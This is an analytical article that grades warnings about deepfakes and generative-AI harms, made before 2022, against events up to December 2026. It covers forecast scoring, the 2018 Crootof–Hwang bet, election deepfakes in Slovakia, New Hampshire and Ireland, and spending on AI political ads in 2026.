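# Forecasts of generative AI harms made before 2022, graded against what happened

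## How can a warning about AI written before 2022 be graded?

Generative AI is software trained on many existing examples to produce new text, images, audio or video. A language model, the kind that produces text, learns from a large amount of writing to predict which words come next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

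Between about 2013 and the end of 2021, researchers, police bodies, companies, journalists and campaigners warned that deepfakes would disrupt elections, machines would mass-produce propaganda, criminals would clone voices, and whole occupations would lose their work. Most of the public encountered the technology only afterwards. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone who published before 1 January 2022 was writing before mass-market chatbots existed, so that date is a convenient line between forecasts and commentary.

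Warnings about AI written before 2022 can be compared with the record of events up to December 2026. The comparison takes some care, because few of them contain a claim that could turn out to be false.

### What the generators could do, 2014 to 2021

A warning about something that already worked deserves less credit than a warning about something nobody had built, so the dates matter.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, the technique behind many of the early fakes. Hwang (2020) explains the technique in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. One network, the generator, produces fakes. Another, the discriminator, sees fakes mixed with real examples and tries to tell them apart. The result of each round trains both networks, so the discriminator gets better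 at catching fakes and the generator at making fakes that pass. The GANs of 2014 produced small, blurry images of digits and faces. Synthetic voices at the time still sounded artificial, and text generators became incoherent within a sentence or two.

In 2017, researchers at the chip-maker Nvidia produced sharp, high-resolution faces of people who do not exist, a University of Washington team altered video of Barack Obama so that his mouth matched recordings of his voice, and a start-up called Lyrebird offered rough imitations of a voice from about a minute of speech. That December, the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn performers. A program called FakeApp soon let people without programming skills do the same. Reddit banned the community, but Hwang recounts that open-source successors replaced FakeApp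 and the method stayed available to anyone.

Text generation caught up in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue an opening line for several plausible paragraphs before its output drifted off topic. OpenAI withheld the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. Meanwhile, consumers and criminals were starting to use faked faces and voices. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, a review of 2019 from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists an appeal against malaria that the footballer David Beckham appeared to deliver in nine languages, a Chinese app named Zao that mapped users' faces onto film characters, and a fraud in which a faked recording of a chief executive's voice cost a British energy company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

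GPT-3 followed in June 2020. It wrote more fluently than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples, but only people OpenAI had approved could use it. Good fake video was still hard to make. According to Hwang (2020), the requirements included a large set of recordings of the target, someone able to build and train the model, and graphics processors costing a few thousand dollars each. The best research teams used up to eight of these processors. In February 2021 fake videos of the actor Tom Cruise spread on TikTok, and the law firm WilmerHale cited them as an example of the trend in *FBI Warns Companies of “Almost Certain” Threats from Deepfakes* (2021). A visual-effects artist had made them with the help of an impersonator. By then OpenAI had also shown DALL·E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, but the public could not use it.

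At the end of 2021, a forecaster could see that AI could produce faces of invented people for free, voices that fooled people if made with some effort, fluent but unreliable text, and video that was convincing only if a specialist made it.

### Why most warnings resist scoring

A forecast is resolvable if its event, threshold and date are specific enough that two honest judges would agree on whether it came true. Very few of the warnings come close to being that specific.

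Some early warnings about AI described what could happen without predicting that it would. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American law professors Chesney and Citron asked readers to imagine a fake video, released the day before an election, in which a candidate seems to say something inflammatory. The scenario specified no country, year or likelihood. *Deepfake Election 2020 Scenarios Feedback*, by Diakopoulos and Johnson, openly presented seven "fictitious scenarios" about the 2020 American election and asked for comments. In *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, the journalist Thor Benson described a similar fake at 2 p.m. on 2 November 2020 that got Donald Trump re-elected the next day, but added, "I’m not going to tell you this is something that will happen". The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also described dangers through hedged scenarios.

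Politicians and security people preferred the word "could". *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collected eleven public warnings about that vote, and six of them rely on the word. Senator Marco Rubio spoke of a realistic fake video that "could undermine our elections", and Senator Ben Sasse thought the technology could "spur military conflicts around the world". A warning like this counts as correct if the harm occurs but can't be marked wrong if it doesn't, because the speaker said only that it could happen. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, hedged twice in TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable*, saying that deepfakes could affect the election, "but not in the way we think".

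A forecast without a date is hard to grade, even when it is strongly worded. Meneses quotes Chesney and Citron saying that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". That is close to certainty but gives no date, so events can confirm it and never refute it. A dated forecast also needs a threshold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the summer of 2018 that deepfakes were probably less than five years from fooling "the untrained ear and eye", a line that InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* repeated that November. The deadline of 2023 is clear enough, but the forecast doesn't specify which people would be fooled, how often, or by what kind of deepfake. It also predicts what the technology can do rather than any particular harm.

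Police forecasts look easier to grade than most. In March 2021, the FBI notice *Malicious Actors Almost Certainly Will Leverage Synthetic Content* warned American companies that this would happen in hacking and foreign influence within 12 to 18 months, or by March to September 2022. US intelligence agencies reserve "almost certainly" for probabilities of 95% to 99%, so the forecast has a date and something close to a number. But the notice also stated that foreign actors were already using synthetic content in their influence campaigns, so that half of the forecast predicted only that they would continue. The other half predicted that criminals and foreign hackers would "increasingly" use it for targeted phishing, but gave no quantity for checking the increase.

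Some of the plainest statements came from less prominent authors. A year before the 2020 election, the security firm Nisos wrote that it did "not anticipate widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns", and said its forecast covered that election. "Widespread" is vague, but specific enough to grade. Adam Dodge, legal director of a Californian organisation for victims of domestic violence, told Knowable Magazine in 2020 that sexual deepfakes would increasingly target people who were not celebrities. He specified the victims, the method and the offenders (unsophisticated ones, who no longer needed a real nude photograph to make a threat), but gave no date.

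### A grade in five parts

A warning can be graded on five points, because a single mark of right or wrong would hide which parts of it were accurate. The points are whether the harm occurred, when, at what scale, who caused it and who was harmed, and how it came about. Each point is marked borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or not judgeable. A point is not judgeable if the warning was too vague to test or there is too little evidence about the outcome.

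A warning can be right in one part and wrong in another. In March 2019 The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* looked back on a year of alarm about fake political videos. It pointed out that the real damage was being done to women whose faces strangers had pasted into pornography, which most coverage treated as an "embarrassing sideshow". A writer who predicted in 2018 that people would soon use face-swapping to abuse politicians was right that abuse would occur but wrong about the victims. Grading that warning only as a success or a failure would leave out one of these results.

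This scheme gives no credit for vagueness. A warning without a date can't be graded on timing, and one that gives no hint of quantity can't be graded on scale. The FBI notice, for example, was right on timing only in the trivial sense that the activity had started before the notice was published, and it gives no indication of scale.

A false alarm is a harm that someone forecast but that did not occur in the stated time. A miss is a harm that occurred but that nobody forecast, or that forecasters ranked as minor. The Verge called the feared wave of political deepfakes a "false alarm", and by its own account the neglect of pornographic deepfakes was a miss. A warning with no stated time can't become a false alarm, so counting false alarms favors forecasters who said only "sooner or later" over the few who named a year. Some false alarms may also be self-defeating forecasts, meaning warnings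 that led people to prevent the harm. Meneses explains the absence of the feared wave in 2020 this way.

### The Brier score, and why it rarely applies

Forecasters who give probabilities can have a proper score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual one in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of N questions one takes the average:

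B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Metaculus, a website whose users put probabilities on future events, provides real examples. Its *FAQ* calls a question "resolved" once the outcome is known, and the forecasters then receive their scores. In 2018, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* asked whether such a video would get more than two million views. The 81 people who answered put the chance at 20%, and the question resolved no, for a score of (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. In October of that year, *Will the US midterms be hacked?* (AdamK, 2018) drew a collective answer of 45% and also resolved no, for a score of 0.2025. For comparison, a question from after the 2022 cut-off, *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), asked whether a damaging deepfake would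 make the front page of a major news source. The community gave 75% and the question resolved yes, for a score of (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. The average of the three scores is about 0.10.

A forecaster who believes the chance is q but announces p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². That sum is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. If the deepfake of a candidate had appeared, the 20% forecast would have received a score of 0.64, and a more confident forecast of 5% would have received about 0.90.

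A Brier score requires a probability, and "could", "imagine" and "within the realm of possibility" don't supply one. A judge who assigned numbers to those phrases would be scoring the judge's own reading of them. If "almost certainly" in the FBI's notice is read as 95% to 99%, and the event is counted as having happened, the notice scores between 0.0001 and 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. That mainly reflects how safe the prediction was. A single score is also weak evidence of skill. Events that a crowd gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, and it takes many questions to check whether they do, but most of the people who issued these warnings wrote only one document each.

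### The wager of 2018

One early dispute about deepfakes specified an event, a threshold and a date. In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disturb an election campaign by the end of the year. Tim Hwang, who directed an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI at Harvard and MIT and later wrote the NATO paper, bet against it. Crootof would get a Manhattan cocktail if she won, and those betting against it would get a tropical drink if she lost.

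Published accounts of the bet give different terms. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, described a video "about a political candidate" that receives more than 2 million views before being debunked, by the end of 2018, and its headline tied the bet to the American midterm elections. *Wired*, which Political Wire quoted in the last days of the midterm campaign, referred to "an electoral campaign somewhere in the world" and specified that machine-learning software must have generated the video. A nearly identical Metaculus question covered only national candidates in the United States. A fake video of a Brazilian candidate would have counted under *Wired*'s terms and arguably under *IEEE Spectrum*'s, but not under those of Metaculus.

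The clause about debunking matters more than the number of views. A political deepfake had passed two million views before the bet was made. In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele spoke through the face of Barack Obama. It drew about five million views on Facebook and more than five million on YouTube, according to *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020). But Obama was not a candidate, and the video was debunked from the start because BuzzFeed presented it as a demonstration of the technology. The bet also required a video made by machine learning, which excluded a clip of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta that the White House circulated in November 2018. Someone had sped up the clip to make him look rough with an intern. It was deceptive, political and widely seen, but it was a cheapfake, a misleading clip made by ordinary editing.

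Crootof lost the bet. That December, Hwang noted in Undark (2018) that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms, and InformationWeek had found no credible evidence of an effect on the elections. The following March, The Verge surveyed troll campaigns in several countries and reported that the tens of thousands of fake accounts unmasked by Twitter and Facebook had not produced "a single deepfake video". On the five-part grade, Crootof's side of the bet is not borne out on occurrence, timing or scale. The other two parts, culprit and route, are not judgeable because the harm did not happen.

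Suppose an alarmed theory of propagandists gives the event a 60% chance within the half-year, and a sceptical theory gives it 10%. Someone who finds the two theories equally plausible, and then learns that nothing happened, should cut their trust in the alarmed theory from 50% to about 31%, which is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9). That is a meaningful drop but far from a refutation. Crootof also didn't need to think the event likely to take the bet, since people will accept poor odds when the stake is a drink and the point is to start a conversation.

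The result also leaves Hwang's reasons mostly untested. He argued in Undark that "Propagandists are pragmatists" who want the most disinformation for the least money, and that a mislabelled photograph does the job, while machine learning cost a great deal for little extra benefit. The outcome fits that account, but it fits equally well with the technology being a year or two short of good enough. The Verge's evidence distinguishes these explanations better than the bet does, since it found that groups with both motive and resources chose cruder methods when the tools were available. Hwang later bet that deepfakes would make no "significant appearance" in 2020 either. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, agrees that synthetic media had very little impact on that election, and mentions one notable incident, an invented person with a GAN-made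 profile picture in a campaign against Joe Biden's son. But the second bet used the word "significant" in place of the two million views, so it would have been much harder to settle if events had been less clear.

Last, the bet covered about half a year. In June 2025, DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's disinformation research lab, reported in *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* that a fake announcement by Mark Carney about transport rules had gathered more than two million views. Carney had already won his election, so even this video might not have won the bet. By April 2026, according to The American Prospect (2026), the Republican senators' campaign committee had released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, with "AI Generated" in tiny letters in the corner. Under the 2018 terms, a judge would have to decide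 whether that label counts as debunking.

### Seven ways of reaching a forecast

Crootof and Hwang disagreed about the world and also reasoned differently. The type of reasoning in a warning may predict its success better than the author's profession does. Seven styles of reasoning recur in the warnings, and many documents mix two or three.

- Extending observed abuse: the author starts from a harm that victims already report and expects more of it, as Dodge did with domestic abusers.
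- Offender's costs and incentives: the author asks what a wrongdoer would gain over the cheaper methods at hand, as Hwang did in Undark.
- Extrapolating capability: the author projects how good the technology will become and assumes that use will follow.
- Analogy with a recent event: the author expects the last shock again in new form. Meneses finds that the basic fear about 2020 was a repeat of 2016 with deepfakes in the role of fake news.
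- Scenario writing: the author tells a plausible story, usually without a probability, as Chesney and Citron did.
- Panel ranking: a group of experts scores a list of threats for likelihood, harm or difficulty, and the organisers publish the order.
- Task-by-task matching: the author splits an occupation into its tasks and asks which of them a machine could do, the usual method in forecasts about jobs.

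### Three distortions

Hindsight affects how a judge reads a vague text. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some readers how a historical episode had ended, and they judged that ending to have been more likely than did readers who had not been told. The same could easily happen with Hwang's NATO paper, published in May 2020. Hwang suggested that malicious actors might use conversational agents to create "swarms of false identities", which sounds prescient after ChatGPT. He also expected video fakes to rely on human scriptwriters "for the foreseeable future", a month before GPT-3 came out. Someone who knows the outcome could quote either passage alone to make him look right or wrong. A fair grader would assess both passages and treat the first as a claim about what might happen.

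A grade needs a date as much as a forecast does, because verdicts given in 2019 and December 2026 can differ without either judge having made a mistake. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", and Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed this soon after. More than four years after the first alarms, a retrospective in the AI Incident Database still quoted Henry Ajder, an expert on synthetic media, as saying there had been "nothing like what people have been really fearing". All of these were reasonable readings of the evidence at the time.

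Selection is a subtler problem, because it happens before grading starts. Frightening forecasts spread more widely than dull ones. Meneses describes the Nisos forecast as "a clear minority opinion", and it does look like one beside his eleven warnings, but he had set out to collect warnings. Hwang and The Verge had published their doubts by early 2019, and CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* reported that experts agreed a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote. They worried more that the mere existence of deepfakes would do damage. It is quite possible that most specialists were calm about candidate videos while most headlines were not. If so, a tally of famous warnings would measure the judgement of editors and senators but attribute their errors to the experts.

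Some warnings are hard to grade because nobody measures the outcome well. Twitter said that in the days around the 2020 vote it had labelled 300,000 tweets as misleading, 0.2% of all election-related posts. Its summary did not mention deepfakes, which could mean there were none worth mentioning or that nobody counted. Automated counting was unreliable. The winning program in Facebook's 2020 detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection. The most quoted statistic of the period, that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, came from Deeptrace, a firm that sold detection software. The proportion may well be about right, but it covers only the videos that one company could find online and leaves out fakes passed from phone to phone. Machine-written text usually carries no visible trace of its origin, so counts of AI propaganda mainly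 cover operators who were caught. Whether a fake tipped an election depends on how people would have voted without it, which no one can observe.

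## Did deepfakes disrupt elections as predicted?

Warnings about deepfakes and elections usually predict both that convincing fakes of politicians will circulate during campaigns and that those fakes will change how people vote, or even who wins. These predictions need separate grades, because a forecaster can easily be right about the first and wrong about the second. Journalists and researchers have kept rough counts of the fakes since 2018, but the effect on votes mostly has to be inferred.

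### What forecasters expected for 2018 and 2020

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron put a draft of *Deep Fakes* online in July 2018, more than a year before the California Law Review published it. Its best-known scenario is a fake released on the eve of a vote. They argued that people can usually correct a lie given enough time, but that some decisions happen at a fixed moment and can't be reversed. They called these moments "decisional chokepoints". A fake released a few hours before the polls open only has to fool people until they close, so even a fairly poor one can work. Their precedent was the French presidential election of 2017, when hackers published emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, with forgeries mixed in, just before France's legally required pre-election campaign silence. Macron still won by a wide margin, but they worried that a convincing recording released with the same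 timing would do more damage than forged documents.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College who specialises in detecting doctored images, gave more exact dates than most forecasters. In July 2018 he told the Associated Press that he expected Americans to start seeing deepfakes in that November's midterms and the 2020 presidential election. This was an easy forecast to meet, since a handful of fakes would arguably count as a start, and it concerned only whether fakes would appear, not whether they would affect results.

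On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. About three weeks earlier, someone had slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she sounded drunk, and the clip had drawn millions of views on Facebook. It was a cheapfake, made without AI, but it influenced the mood of the hearing. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, described several scenarios, including a foreign state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe. He told social media companies to write their rules now and not in 2021, "after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". Citron testified, along with Jack Clark of OpenAI, David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's research programme on detecting doctored media, and Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who studies Russian influence operations. Schiff was warning about what would follow if the companies waited,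 but he named an election and a rough quantity of deepfakes. Politico's headline on the hearing described lawmakers as bracing for a "swarm".

Much of the press coverage before 2020 relied on hypothetical cases, such as Thor Benson's example of a fake appearing at 2 p.m. on the day before the vote. In September 2019, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published a more useful list of expectations for the 2020 election. It included deepfake videos of candidates, false information meant to keep people from voting, and more false stories from domestic sources than from foreign ones. The last two predictions were much more accurate than the first. The most damaging falsehood of 2020 was that someone had stolen the election, and it came from the sitting president, who did not need faked footage to spread it.

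### Why the sceptics expected cheaper tricks

In September 2019 Britt Paris and Joan Donovan published *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* through Data & Society, a research institute in New York. The paper covers techniques ranging from machine learning to things anyone with a phone can do, such as speeding a clip up, slowing it down, cutting it, restaging it, or posting it with a false caption. It argues that photographs and film never proved anything by themselves. Courts and newspapers developed habits of vouching for them, and people believed an image largely because of who vouched for it. Social media weakened those habits and gave every clip, crude or polished, the same chance of reaching millions. If that is right, more realistic fakes would add little to political deception, and software that looks for traces of machine learning would miss most of the problem.

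Tim Hwang reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in July 2020. The report expands on his earlier point that propagandists economize. A custom deepfake takes data, skill and computing time, and something distinctive in the output may help investigators trace its maker. Each of these is a reason to prefer a crude edit that takes five minutes.

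Hwang expected crude deepfakes to multiply as off-the-shelf tools became easier to use, but he thought detectors could largely contain them. He thought custom fakes made by technically sophisticated groups, which would be harder to detect, would be the greater danger over time.

The sceptics disagreed with Chesney and Citron on different points. Paris and Donovan doubted that quality matters much to persuasion. Hwang's case depends on the relative prices of generated and edited video, which can change. By his reasoning, propagandists would switch to generated video if it became cheaper, so a rise in political deepfakes after about 2023 doesn't refute him, though it would count against anyone who had quoted him as saying that deepfakes were hype.

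### The quiet elections of 2018 and 2020

The 2018 midterms passed without a notable deepfake, which decided the wager. The one clear political example that year came from Belgium, where a Flemish socialist party circulated a video under its own name in May that showed Donald Trump urging Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement. The party said it had meant the video as an obvious joke to draw people to a petition, but some viewers thought it was real. The video had no bearing on an election.

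In February 2020, India's Bharatiya Janata Party altered the lip movements of Manoj Tiwari, its leader in Delhi, so that he seemed to deliver a campaign message in Haryanvi, a dialect spoken by many migrant workers in the city. Vice reported that the party sent its fake videos to some 5,800 WhatsApp groups, and the party estimated that they reached about 15 million people. The videos did not impersonate an opponent, and the party lost the election heavily.

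Most of the clips that caused trouble in the 2020 American campaign were ordinary edits. In March Dan Scavino, Trump's social media director, posted a speech by Joe Biden with the end of a sentence cut off, so that Biden seemed to say the country could only re-elect Trump. In August Scavino posted a video in which Biden appeared to fall asleep during a television interview; its maker had pasted Biden into old footage of a different guest. Machine learning played a much smaller part. The campaign against Biden's son used an invented author with a generated face. A campaign-reform group called RepresentUs made advertisements in which deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un mocked American democracy, and told viewers the footage was fake.

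At the end of 2020, a grader would have called Schiff's warning a false alarm and accepted Farid's forecast only on the weak reading of "start". The evidence on Paris and Donovan's forecast was better than usual, because the same campaign contained both deepfakes and cheapfakes, and the cheapfakes clearly did more. Platforms had by then adopted rules on deceptive synthetic media, which may have discouraged some people, but the rules can't explain the whole pattern because they also covered many cheapfakes, which continued to appear.

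### Slovakia, New Hampshire and the elections of 2024

The scenario of a fake timed for the last days of a campaign came true in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, during the legal silence on campaigning, a fake recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and the journalist whose voice also appeared said it was fake, and fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse found signs of manipulation. His party finished second with about 18% of the vote, against 23% for Robert Fico's party. The case closely matches Chesney and Citron's reasoning, including the silence, which made the recording harder to answer.

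Many news reports went further and suggested that the recording had swung the vote. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed this in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2024. Slovaks already had unusually low trust in their institutions, and prominent politicians were spreading false stories without AI. A five-point gap is also a lot to attribute to one audio clip. The suspicion is understandable because some polls had put Progressive Slovakia level or slightly ahead, but polls are often off by a few points.

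On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of Biden's voice urged them to stay at home and save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant then working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the call, and later said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden was not on the ballot but won with about 64% of the vote through write-ins.

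Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined this call and one other case most closely in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that the call was a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it. To succeed, it also had to convince people that the president had personally phoned to ask them not to vote. American law already restricted such calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million.

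Their wider analysis covered all 78 entries in a database that *Wired* magazine had compiled of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of 22 entries in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the campaign's own material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. For the 39 deceptive entries, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Four of these 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive entries among 74 political ones.

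Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the limited effect of better tools to demand. They argue that people seek out claims that fit what they already think and don't inspect them closely, so crude fakes are good enough. People on the other side will reject a claim however well the fake is made, so extra fakes compete for the attention of the same committed minority. Counts of misinformation fit this account. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 vote. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one.

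I find no reason to doubt the figures, but the conclusion needs care.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly assessing their own forecast. Under their test of intent, some effective propaganda also counts as harmless. In Indonesia, Michigan Public (2024) reported, the party Golkar made a deepfake video of the dead dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. No viewer could have thought he was alive. The cost estimates are for single items, so they show little about the cost of making a thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that getting people to see a fake is the hard part, and that AI does not make that cheaper. They add that their account of demand may fit best in polarised countries with close races, where voters already hear plenty from both sides.

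Other findings from 2024 were similar. Meta said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. That figure covers only items that fact-checkers chose to examine and recognised as AI, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. According to Vice, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. In the United States, a September 2024 article in Fortune described many of the fake images in circulation as too cartoonish to fool anyone, though some helped spread the false story that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating pets.

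Campaigns were also reluctant to use AI. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns. Only a handful of candidates were using AI, and three of the companies said campaigns would buy only if the public never found out. Internal polls had shown that voters were nervous about the technology. Hwang's list of costs did not include the harm to a campaign's reputation from using a fake, which applies even when the fake is nearly free to make.

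The low counts may be incomplete. Brookings noted that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the presidential election. A Purdue University team that also counted posts by ordinary users found just under 500 going back to 2017, and even that collection was far from representative. Counting any missed AI fakes would narrow the gap with cheapfakes but probably not close it, since fact-checkers miss cheapfakes as well.

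### Campaigns publish their own fakes, 2025 and 2026

Last-minute fakes by unknown people continued in 2025. In the final days of Ireland's presidential campaign that October, a fake news bulletin showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. That same month, though, the Republican senators' campaign committee published a video of a fake Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying a line that the real Schumer had given to a news site. Andrew Cuomo's New York mayoral campaign posted an AI-generated attack on his opponent Zohran Mamdani and then deleted it. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact still found campaigns wary of a backlash. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped to normalise it.

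The best measurements for 2026 come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. It finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and having staff watch for AI visuals, and it takes its spending estimates from AdImpact, a commercial tracker. In late May, the group estimated that at least $19.7 million had been spent on AI ads, roughly 1% of what congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 ads and more than $137 million (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). In 2024 it had detected less than $50,000.

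After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributed its headline total to the journalism institute Poynter and added that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That percentage may describe spending instead, because in October Republicans accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money. Raising their share of ads to 90% in three weeks would have taken about 200 more Republican ads and no new Democratic ones.

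In September, 69% of the AI-generated political ads, representing 78% of the spending, carried no disclaimer about AI, and by October the share of ads without one was above 70%. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. The true share is probably higher, because Wesleyan finds AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers and is more likely to miss ads without them. Even when ads were labelled, the label could be brief. KEYT reported that the tiny one on the Senate committee's deepfake of James Talarico first appeared for about three seconds.

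Not all of the 220 ads in these totals are deepfakes, because Wesleyan counts any ad made partly with AI. The uses range from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to a full imitation of an opponent. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, described the Talarico video as one of three recent deepfake ads by national Republicans. The committee defended the video by saying that viewers were hearing Talarico's own words. Ken Paxton, his Republican opponent, could not use that defence for an ad in which a generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented monologue about God and gender.

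Almost all of the forecasts described a hidden saboteur, often a foreign one, whose fake would work only until someone exposed it. In 2026 the typical fake was a paid advertisement from a campaign or an allied group. Forecasters could have predicted this from evidence available by 2020. Parties in Belgium and Delhi had already published deepfakes under their own names, and the White House and Trump's staff had circulated cheapfakes, such as the sped-up clip of Jim Acosta and the edited clips of Biden.

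The $187 million mostly paid for showing the ads, and the October figures average more than $600,000 per ad. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that distribution is the expensive part. Their view that improving technology would change little is less well supported, because cheap generation changed what campaigns chose to distribute.

### Did any of it change a result?

There is no confirmed case of a deepfake deciding an election. The Social Science Research Council states without qualification that generative AI did not affect the outcomes of the 2024 American elections. That is very likely true, but the evidence can't fully establish it because we can't observe the same elections without the fakes. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact was yet to be seen. A month after the midterms, there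 still seems to be no published estimate of it.

In 59 experiments reported in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed political ads to random groups of Americans. On average, an ad moved support for a candidate by less than one percentage point. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found in a 2021 paper that people were no more likely to believe an invented scandal from a deepfake video than from the same story in text or audio. Together, these findings suggest that a deepfake ad has about the same small effect as another attack ad. In a race decided by a few hundred votes, even an effect that small might have changed the result.

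The 2026 elections could differ from those experiments. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an ad's emotional effect can persist even in viewers who know it is synthetic. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that candidates may have to spend time answering fakes instead of presenting their platforms. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk, because voters in both parties distrust AI and the real quotations might have served him better. A Marist poll from March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Some experts worry less that voters will believe the fakes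 than that this distrust will let politicians disown genuine recordings, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

### Grades as of December 2026

At the end of 2020, the warnings looked like false alarms. At the end of 2024, they looked right about a few incidents, such as those in Slovakia and New Hampshire, but wrong about how many deepfakes there would be. As of December 2026, AI-made material is a normal part of American campaign advertising, which would have surprised most of the sceptics' readers, though perhaps not Hwang himself. The forecasts that named 2018 or 2020 were still wrong.

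| Forecast | Did it happen? | When | Scale | By and against whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron (2018): a fake appears just before a vote | Borne out: Slovakia, New Hampshire, Ireland | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: candidates were the targets, but most makers are unknown | Borne out |
| Chesney and Citron (2018): such a fake tips a result | Not judgeable: no confirmed case, no deadline | Not judgeable | Not judgeable | Not judgeable | Not judgeable |
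| Farid (2018): fakes start to appear in the 2018 and 2020 American votes | Partly borne out: a few in 2020 | Partly borne out: 2020 but not 2018 | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not judgeable | Not judgeable |
| Schiff (2019): viral deepfakes pollute the 2020 election | Not borne out | Not borne out | Not borne out | Not judgeable | Not judgeable |
| Paris and Donovan (2019): crude edits do most of the deceiving | Borne out up to 2024 | Not judgeable: no date | Borne out in 2024, at seven to one in the American count | Not judgeable: no culprit named | Borne out |
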